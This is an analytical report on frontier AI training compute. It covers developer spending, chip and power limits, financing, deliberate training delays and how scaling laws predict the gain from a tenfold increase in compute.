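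Research and training compete with serving users for these chips. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI, which drew on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. In 2025 the total rose to about $16.3 billion, split roughly equally between the two. Spending on research and development therefore rose by about 60%, while spending on serving users more than quadrupled and made up about two-thirds of the increase. These sums are approximate, partly because Epoch AI had to assume how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025.

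Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, such as experiments and smaller trial runs. Under Epoch's mid-range assumptions, the final run for GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, or 8% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on this computing that year.

A developer can therefore make its largest run much larger or smaller without buying more chips. If Astra's 100,000 GPUs were GB200s, they had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, a seventh of what OpenAI already had at the end of 2025.

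### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had more computing power in 2025 than ever before, so a shortage of chips alone cannot explain why GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI had found a better use for its chips.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. After new reasoning methods appeared in September 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less because post-training was so small. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining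 with the same post-training budget. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it chose to. It could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until the total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks both would have taken too long. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts huge numbers of tasks, and a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on each one. The methods were new and needed many experiments, which also use compute. They also needed good training tasks, which people had to design.

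Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a small one.

The argument is an inference from costs and incentives, and OpenAI has not confirmed it, but it fits what other companies did. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over that time. The largest runs kept growing but often did not produce the best models. Training compute also excludes much of the compute used in development. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute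 to develop than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Post-training could grow quickly only while it was a small part of the total. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it from then on would require a large increase in the whole budget. OpenAI was also opening data centres faster than it was enlarging its training runs, which left it with spare capacity for a much larger run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It said a shortage of good pretraining data or of reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this.

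The prediction appears to have been right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's upper estimate for GPT-4.5 is 100,000 H100s. Astra used more GPUs than that, and each GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at the same precision. Astra therefore used more compute than GPT-4.5 unless it trained for less than 40% as long or at much lower utilisation. If the total was 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, it also exceeded the 10^27 that Transformer calculated GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old GPT pattern. On that reading, the run came about a year late, and the delay had more to do with how OpenAI used its chips than with how many it had.

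### How wrong outside estimates can be

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, anyone can calculate the training compute to within a small margin. Developers don't publish these figures for most leading models, so outsiders have to estimate the compute from indirect evidence.

One way to estimate a model's training compute is from the number of chips and the length of the run. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and a third party's estimate, and a run of 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the low figures give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high figures give 5.6 × 10^26. Both totals double if OpenAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic.

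The size of a training run can also be estimated from its cost, since dividing the cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI could only estimate that the run took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

Outsiders also guess the number of parameters, often from the model's speed and price, and estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. The guess is uncertain partly because the price includes an unknown profit margin. Developers also tend to increase training data along with parameters. If an estimate assumes that the two grow in proportion, a parameter count that is double the true number makes the compute estimate four times too high.

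Finally, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by up to 5 at the edge of the 90% interval. For GPT-4.5, the method gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the lowest hardware-based estimate. It can underestimate the compute of a large model with disappointing scores, so the hardware-based estimate is more trustworthy here.

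Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three grades, with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. Even the best grade spans a ninefold range, nearly as wide as the tenfold jump that people want to detect. When training compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth.

The chip count reported for GPT-6 Astra could be misread by a factor of 72. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI had trained the model on "100K+" Grace Blackwell chips in "NVLink72" racks. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that the number could refer to GPUs or to racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so the run used either about 100,000 GPUs in 1,400 racks or about 7.2 million GPUs in 100,000 racks. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says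 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gave the number as GPUs in its headline and as "server racks" in its text.

The second reading is physically impossible. Servers for 7.2 million GB200s would draw about 13 gigawatts, seven times the capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. They would also have the computing power of about 18 million H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips then operating in the world had the power of 16 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, specified the unit in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called Astra the company's first run on "more than 100,000 GPUs".

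The compute is very uncertain even if the number of chips is known. 100,000 GB200s would have performed 4 × 10^26 FLOP if they trained for 60 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, but ten times as much, 4 × 10^27, if they trained for 180 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 50%. *GPT-6*, a page on the tracking site LifeArchitect.ai, gives approximate pretraining dates of January to July 2026, which would suggest a long run, but it cites no evidence from OpenAI. Brockman also said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, so the chips may not have spent all their time on pretraining.

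Huang added in his post that another 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next", but he did not say that OpenAI would use them all for one run. If they are GB200s and all train one model for three months, the run would reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be four times Astra's total, and on trend if the model came out in mid-2027.

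## Can power, chip supply and money support another tenfold increase?

A training run ten times larger than GPT-6 Astra's would take about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a model of that scale would arrive around February 2028, 17 months after Astra. Power, chips and money can probably support it by about then, if enough training data exists. The next tenfold increase, which would follow in mid-2029 on the same trend, looks much harder.

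Assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, a developer could reach 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in any of these ways:

| Chip | Length of run | Packages | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 3 months | 1,000,000 | 2.5 GW |
| GB200 | 8.6 months | 350,000 | 0.9 GW |
| Rubin | 3 months | 290,000 | 0.7–1.0 GW |
| Rubin | 8.6 months | 100,000 | 0.25–0.35 GW |

The power figures include servers and networking. Rubin's range is wide because NVIDIA's plans imply 2.5 kilowatts per package, while outside estimates of a rack's power imply about 3.4 kilowatts. Astra's total could be several times too high or too low, and the package and gigawatt figures would change in proportion.

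### Power and sites

Each chip generation does more arithmetic per watt, but Blackwell does only 1.5 times as much as Hopper. A cluster of 100,000 Hopper H100s draws about 150 MW. A rack of 72 Blackwell GB200 packages draws 140–180 kW, so 400,000 packages need about 1 GW. The GB200 cluster has ten times the computing power of the H100 cluster and uses nearly seven times as much electricity. Rubin should do 2.5 to 3.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as the GB200 at 8 bits, which is why it would sharply cut the power needed for the next tenfold run.

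Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so the sites that could host a run in early 2028 are already under construction. The table shows the largest site's capacity at several dates, based on Epoch AI's records and projections. Astra's run used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | Compared with Astra's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 0.1 million | 0.4 |
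| New Carlisle | December 2025 | 0.47 million | 1.9 |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1.5 million | 6 |
| Goodnight | October 2027 (planned) | 2.0 million | 8 |
| Cedar Rapids | November 2027 (planned) | 3.5 million | 14 |
| Hyperion | January 2028 (planned) | 3.7 million | 15 |

Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion would be the first sites able to complete the next tenfold run in three months. With a few more months for post-training and testing, the model would come out in mid-2028, slightly behind the trend. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could already complete the same run in about five months, but only if all its chips trained one model. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

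Since August 2024, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months. At that pace, the largest site grows tenfold in 23 months, while training runs grow tenfold in 17. This gap matters little for now because Astra's cluster was much smaller than the largest site. It would matter by mid-2029, when a run ten times larger again would need 7–10 GW of Rubin chips for three months, or about a third of that for 8.6 months. For comparison, all the world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chips newer than Rubin would need less power for the same run, but a developer who wants several gigawatts at one site by early 2029 has to start building around the end of 2026.

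The slowest step is often getting electricity to the site. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists a large power connection, completed grid studies and permits among the things that make a site much more valuable than an empty field. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack saved time by using five sites whose developers already had these. Together the sites will have 1.43 GW for computing equipment, but the largest has only 430 MW.

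A developer who cannot wait for the grid can generate electricity on site, as xAI did with gas turbines at Colossus 1. This usually costs more, but electricity is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if on-site generation doubled the operating costs, the extra $0.9 billion a year would be about 2% of the up-front cost. Turbine deliveries and air-quality permits are likely to be bigger obstacles than price.

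Local opposition may also slow construction. It threatens the sites of 2029 more than those of early 2028, on which work has already begun.

### Chip supply

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales surged, but has since grown only 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of training runs. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because NVIDIA has only recently begun shipping Rubin. If so, growth should pick up in 2027.

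The leading developers' compute has grown faster than this supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, and models from smaller companies. The leaders can buy some of that capacity from its current users. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

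This cannot continue indefinitely because no group of companies can use more than all the chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world's total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t,

which reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in just under five. If the top five grew this fast from a starting share of 40%, they would reach 80% in two and a half years.

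The leading developers' compute could then grow only as fast as chip production. Performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, so quadrupling compute every year would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI suggests yearly spending on AI chips and data centres might reach $1 trillion in 2027. Two years of 2.7-fold growth would take it to about $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to dramatically speed up economic growth.

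A single training run has more room to grow than a company's total computing capacity does. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity for 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, a run at the next tenfold increase would use about a fifth of it with GB200s, or less than a tenth with Rubin. OpenAI could fit such a run into its fleet, but would have fewer chips left for customers and experiments.

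### Memory, packaging and silicon

Three components limit how many AI chips manufacturers can make: the silicon that does the computing, the high-bandwidth memory beside it, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI found that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced silicon. The four companies could get more silicon by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but they had to wait for suppliers to expand to get more memory and packaging.

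Packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The shortage eased as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity over 2025. Memory then became the constraint, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. All three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Advanced silicon may become the next constraint, because Rubin uses a newer manufacturing process and AI will take up a larger share of that process's output.

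During a memory shortage, a new chip can reduce how much computing power the industry can produce. The memory in 100 GB200s is enough for only 65 GB300s, which are no faster at 8 bits, so switching to the GB300 lowers the total 8-bit computing power from a given memory supply. Rubin should have the opposite effect and could speed up the growth of compute, because it supports 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the GB200.

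The shortages raise prices but are unlikely to stop the largest developers from assembling a few hundred thousand chips for one training run. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% during the year, so smaller developers may have to give up capacity first.

### Money

The cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year. This fits with compute growing fivefold a year while the amount of computing each dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold. At these rates, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months, and a run ten times larger than the current largest should cost about six times as much.

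The next tenfold run would cost roughly $2 billion on 1 GW of Rubin chips or $5 billion on 2.5 GW of GB200s. These estimates assume that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion and lasts five years, so three months of use costs about $1.9 billion, plus $0.2 billion to operate it. According to The Information, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang has put the price of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, which would raise the estimates to $2.7 billion and nearly $7 billion.

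Leading developers can afford even a $7 billion training run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, the run would take less than a fifth of a year's compute spending. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the cost of their largest runs can keep rising 3.5-fold a year without taking a much larger share of their budgets.

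Paying for the data centres is harder, because someone has to find the full $38 billion or more before training starts. The large technology companies that own most of these sites spent $156 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026. If the trend continues, they will spend $770 billion over the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. From that point, further growth would depend on savings, borrowing or new investors.

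So far lenders have been willing to fund the expansion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the project when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. That company leases the systems to Anthropic for five years and uses the payments to repay the investors, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying.

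Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. However, most of the lenders in the Anthropic deals were relying on more than Anthropic's credit. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors charged 5.75% on most of that debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without this protection, partly because the unprotected debt would also be repaid last. Google provided similar support for the data centres. The deals show that money is available when a large, established supplier shares the risk.

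The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, in its introduction to a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These cloud companies are much smaller than Google or Amazon, so capital could well be their main constraint while the leading developers are still waiting for power and chips. Money is more likely to limit the leading developers around 2028 or 2029, when they will have less room to increase their share of the world's chips and further growth will require total spending to rise faster. That could happen earlier if revenue disappoints and lenders withdraw.

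### Time

Training for longer increases total computation without more chips or power, but it commits a developer to older methods and chips. Beyond about nine months, the developer loses more by starting earlier and missing newer methods and chips than it gains from the extra computation.

Lengthening a run brings diminishing returns well before that limit. In Epoch AI's formula, an 8.6-month run lasts 2.9 times as long as a three-month run but is worth only about 1.5 times as much, so raw FLOP counts overstate the gain. A developer who reaches the next tenfold increase mainly by lengthening the run should expect less improvement than one who reaches it with more chips.

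The best length for a training run also depends on how quickly methods improve. Epoch AI assumes threefold progress a year, within a range of twofold to sixfold. The best length is about 12 months at twofold progress and less than six months at sixfold. If AI systems speed up research into training methods, long runs will become less attractive. Developers can make longer runs more worthwhile by adding new chips partway through, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering effort.

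Run length will likely be the first of these limits to apply, perhaps in 2027. Epoch AI expects developers could respond by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several clusters.

### Training across several sites

Training a model across several sites lets a developer draw on more than one local grid. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected three Amazon sites that serve Anthropic (New Carlisle, Madison and Ridgeland) to have a combined 1.5 million or so H100-equivalents by September 2026. That would match Colossus 2, though the largest of the three has little more than half of Colossus 2's capacity.

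In the simplest arrangement, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. At each step, every site calculates a correction for every parameter. The sites exchange these corrections and apply the average, so their copies stay identical.

The amount of data exchanged is the main difficulty. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, one set of 16-bit corrections takes up 20 terabytes. Sending that in ten seconds requires a connection of 16 terabits per second, about 16,000 times as fast as a one-gigabit home connection. If the connection is slower, expensive chips at every site sit idle.

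Developers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often. Exchanging them every hundred steps instead of every step cuts average traffic a hundredfold, but the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the finished model may have a higher loss. Adding sites also means processing more text in each step. Past a certain point, larger steps make training less efficient, so doubling the chips does not halve the training time. A fault at one site can delay the others.

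These drawbacks are probably acceptable to a developer that cannot get enough power in one place. Multi-site training does not increase the world's supply of chips, but it makes the power available at any one site less of a limit, so the next tenfold run is less likely to have to wait for Hyperion.

### Deliberate delay

Developers may also choose to delay training. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

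Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But at fivefold growth a year, training compute grows only about 20% in six weeks. Even the best outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three, so nobody could detect a six-week delay from the size of the resulting run.

The effect on capability may be smaller still, because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the time for post-training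 anyway, which Anthropic's announcement does not make clear.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cause a delay of about two months according to Lifland's model. Such a rule could slow capability growth without making any training run smaller.

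## What do scaling laws say tenfold compute buys?

A tenfold increase in training compute should remove about a third of a model's reducible loss, the part that a larger model and more data can eliminate. This estimate comes from scaling laws, which researchers fit to small models and then apply to large ones. In published tests, the best fits predicted the loss of runs 100 to 300 times larger than those used for fitting to within 0.3%. The estimate is less certain for the largest runs of 2026, which lie much further beyond the published data.

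### How researchers fit a scaling law

Researchers train many small models that differ in size, amount of training data or both. They then measure each trained model's loss, usually on text it has not seen. Next, they choose a formula with a few unknown constants and find the values that best fit the measured losses. To predict a larger model's loss, they put its size, data or compute into the formula.

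Most of these formulas contain power laws. If y is proportional to x^(−0.1), every tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend.

Developers use this method routinely. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder" of eight models with similar proportions and between 365 million and 35.6 billion active parameters. Microsoft fits their losses to

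L = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants. It tests proposed improvements at several sizes because those that look large in small models often shrink as compute grows. Frontier developers rely almost entirely on formulas like this one to predict large runs, according to *Skaling* (2026). However, a formula with compute as its only input does not show how to divide that compute between a larger model and more data.

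### Larger models or more data?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave the first influential answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.050, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 11%. They advised using most new compute to train larger models. With ten times as much compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data.

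*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reached a different answer using over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. It found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so tenfold compute calls for a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed a compute budget and trained models of different sizes with it. A model that is too small lacks capacity, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough text. The best size is in between, where the loss is lowest. They repeated this for nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and tracked how the best size changed.

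The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured some losses partway through training, before the learning rate had fallen. This made short runs look worse than they were and contributed to the conclusion that extra compute should go mainly into model size. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most in the later work had more than 500 million.

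Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice on a training run about 190 times larger than their biggest fixed budget. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text in the main comparison and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This was strong evidence for using more data, although it compared only two large models.

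### The tenfold calculation

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that includes both model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the loss of the finished model.
- E is the irreducible loss. It remains even for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited data.
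- A and B set how large these two extra losses are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink.

The reducible loss is everything except E. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget can enlarge the model only by using less data. The best division is the point where shifting a little compute either way no longer lowers the loss, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At that division, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both extra losses then shrink at the same rate, so

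reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α as 0.3392 and β as 0.2849. The combined exponent is 0.155, and 10^(−0.155) is 0.70, so increasing compute tenfold cuts the reducible loss by 30%.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658. These combine to 0.178, which gives a cut of 34%. Raising or lowering both exponents by one standard error changes the cut only to 35% or 32%.

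The 34% figure is probably the better estimate for this set of models. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published chart, which added some noise. But they found that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The corrected formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla's ratio, while the original gives about 70.

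The table shows the loss each fit gives when a developer divides compute optimally. The drops are calculated from unrounded losses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, original fit | Drop | Loss, corrected fit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.900 | – | 1.960 | – |
| 10^25 | 1.838 | 0.062 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 1.795 | 0.043 | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10^27 | 1.764 | 0.030 | 1.859 | 0.021 |
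| 10^28 | 1.743 | 0.021 | 1.845 | 0.014 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. On the corrected fit, going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.048. The next tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute and lowers the loss by only 0.032.

At today's frontier, going from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP lowers the total loss by about 1% on either fit. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 power law would give an 11% drop at any scale because it has no irreducible loss, though they recognised that the curve had to flatten eventually.

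A small drop in loss per token can add up over a long text. If the loss falls by 0.014 per token, the probability the model assigns to a typical 1,000-token passage rises by a factor of e^14, or about a million. The scaling law does not show how much more useful the model becomes.

### Departing from the best division

The full 34% cut in reducible loss requires both a larger model and more data. Starting from Chinchilla, the corrected fit gives a 29% cut if the tenfold increase in compute goes entirely into model size and 27% if it goes entirely into data. The shortfall is small at first, but a second tenfold increase put entirely into model size would cut the remaining reducible loss by only 18%. A shortage of data could therefore greatly reduce the benefit of larger runs.

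Developers often choose a smaller model than the formula recommends because it costs less to run for customers. Microsoft usually trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, but tests most design changes at 100 to 200, which it considers close to the best ratio for its models. On the corrected fit, training an ordinary model at ten times the best ratio raises its reducible loss by about 8% compared with the best use of the same compute. The model is about a third of the size, and the increase in loss is equivalent to giving up a little over a third of the training compute. If the developer keeps the same ratio in its next run, tenfold compute still cuts the reducible loss by about a third.

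### A curve without steps

None of these formulas includes a sudden drop in loss. If methods stay the same, a sudden gain in capability can come only from a sudden change in compute or from the way capability depends on loss. The table shows what both fits predict for several changes in compute.

| Change in compute | Factor | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing H100s one for one with GB200s, at the same precision | 2.5 | 13–15% |
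| One year of growth on the existing trend | 5 | 22–25% |
| A run ten times larger than the last | 10 | 30–34% |

If a training run with ten times the compute of the last one arrives after 12 months instead of the usual 17, its reducible loss is only 10–12% lower than that of an on-trend run. For the loss to be a third lower, the run would need ten times the compute that the trend predicts for its release date.

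### Mixture-of-experts models

The 2022 formula describes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models now use a mixture of experts. They contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 has 962 billion parameters but uses only about 35 billion for each token, partly because it selects 8 of 512 experts in each mixture layer.

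Model size has to be measured differently for mixture-of-experts models. Compute depends on the active parameters, but the inactive ones also help to lower the loss because different tokens use different experts. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the formulas for dense models as inapplicable. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Tencent researchers fitted a replacement using 446 experiments. Their formula includes the amount of data, total and active parameters, the number of active experts, and the share of experts common to all tokens. They found that the best share of active parameters falls as the whole model grows.

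A sparser model, which activates a smaller share of its parameters, can reach a lower loss with the same compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends the 2022 formula with two terms for sparsity and tests it at five compute budgets. At every budget, as sparsity increased, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. Microsoft found that a model family with 256 experts needed about 35% more compute to match one with 1,024, when both used eight experts per token.

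Researchers disagree about whether this advantage lasts in larger models. In 2022, Clark and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as models grew, and Zoph and colleagues found that it fell sharply beyond 256 experts. But Clark's team trained every model on the same amount of data, which Hoffmann and colleagues thought might have understated the benefit. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found instead that the advantage over dense models grew with compute. These newer results are more relevant to current designs, although most of the experiments behind them are far smaller than frontier runs.

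The return on tenfold compute appears to be similar for sparse and dense models. *Universal scaling law* (2026) gives Microsoft's formula for the family that includes MAI-Base-2, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters:

L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(−0.177).

Tenfold compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 33%, almost the same as in the corrected dense fit. If the developer also made the model sparser and gained another factor of 1.35 in efficiency, the cut would be 37%.

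New chips can make sparser models more practical by providing more memory. At 8 bits per parameter, MAI-Base-1 takes up 962 gigabytes, which is more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s but only about 7% of the memory in a GB200 rack. Better hardware might therefore lower the loss by more than its faster arithmetic alone would, though the 35% efficiency gain from quadrupling the number of experts is small compared with a tenfold increase in compute.

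### Tests on larger runs

The fairest test of a scaling law is to predict the result of a large run before it finishes. The Marin team, which publishes its models and methods, did this for a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered its forecast in advance and came within 0.2% of the final loss. The run used 10^23 FLOP, 300 times more than the training used to make the forecast.

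*Universal scaling law* covers a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, and extrapolates about 130-fold in compute. Its prediction came within 0.3% of the final loss. This is a weaker test because the fit also used three measurements from the large run itself, all from the first 23% of training. A developer could use the method to check early on whether a run was going to plan, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to start the run.

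The accuracy of a prediction also depends on the formula. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours of H100 time. In the 2022 formula, extra data helps small and large models at the same rate. Li and colleagues found that this rate changes with model size, so they made B and β depend on N. Their formula, Farseer, predicted the loss of a 25.1-billion-parameter model to within 0.47%, at more than ten times the largest scale in the fit. Its average error over a set of such predictions was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the 2022 formula.

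An error of 2.68% is larger than the roughly 1% improvement in total loss that the older formula predicts from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. Even a 0.3% error would be a quarter to two-fifths of that improvement. The same error mattered much less for the Marin run, because the corrected fit gives a 5% drop in total loss between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. As models grow, loss forecasts therefore have to become more accurate to show whether a tenfold increase in compute delivered the expected gain.

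In Farseer, Li and colleagues also found that 20 tokens per parameter was the best ratio only around 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, and that the best ratio rises steadily with compute. If so, larger runs will need even more data than Hoffmann and colleagues expected.

### How far the fits can stretch

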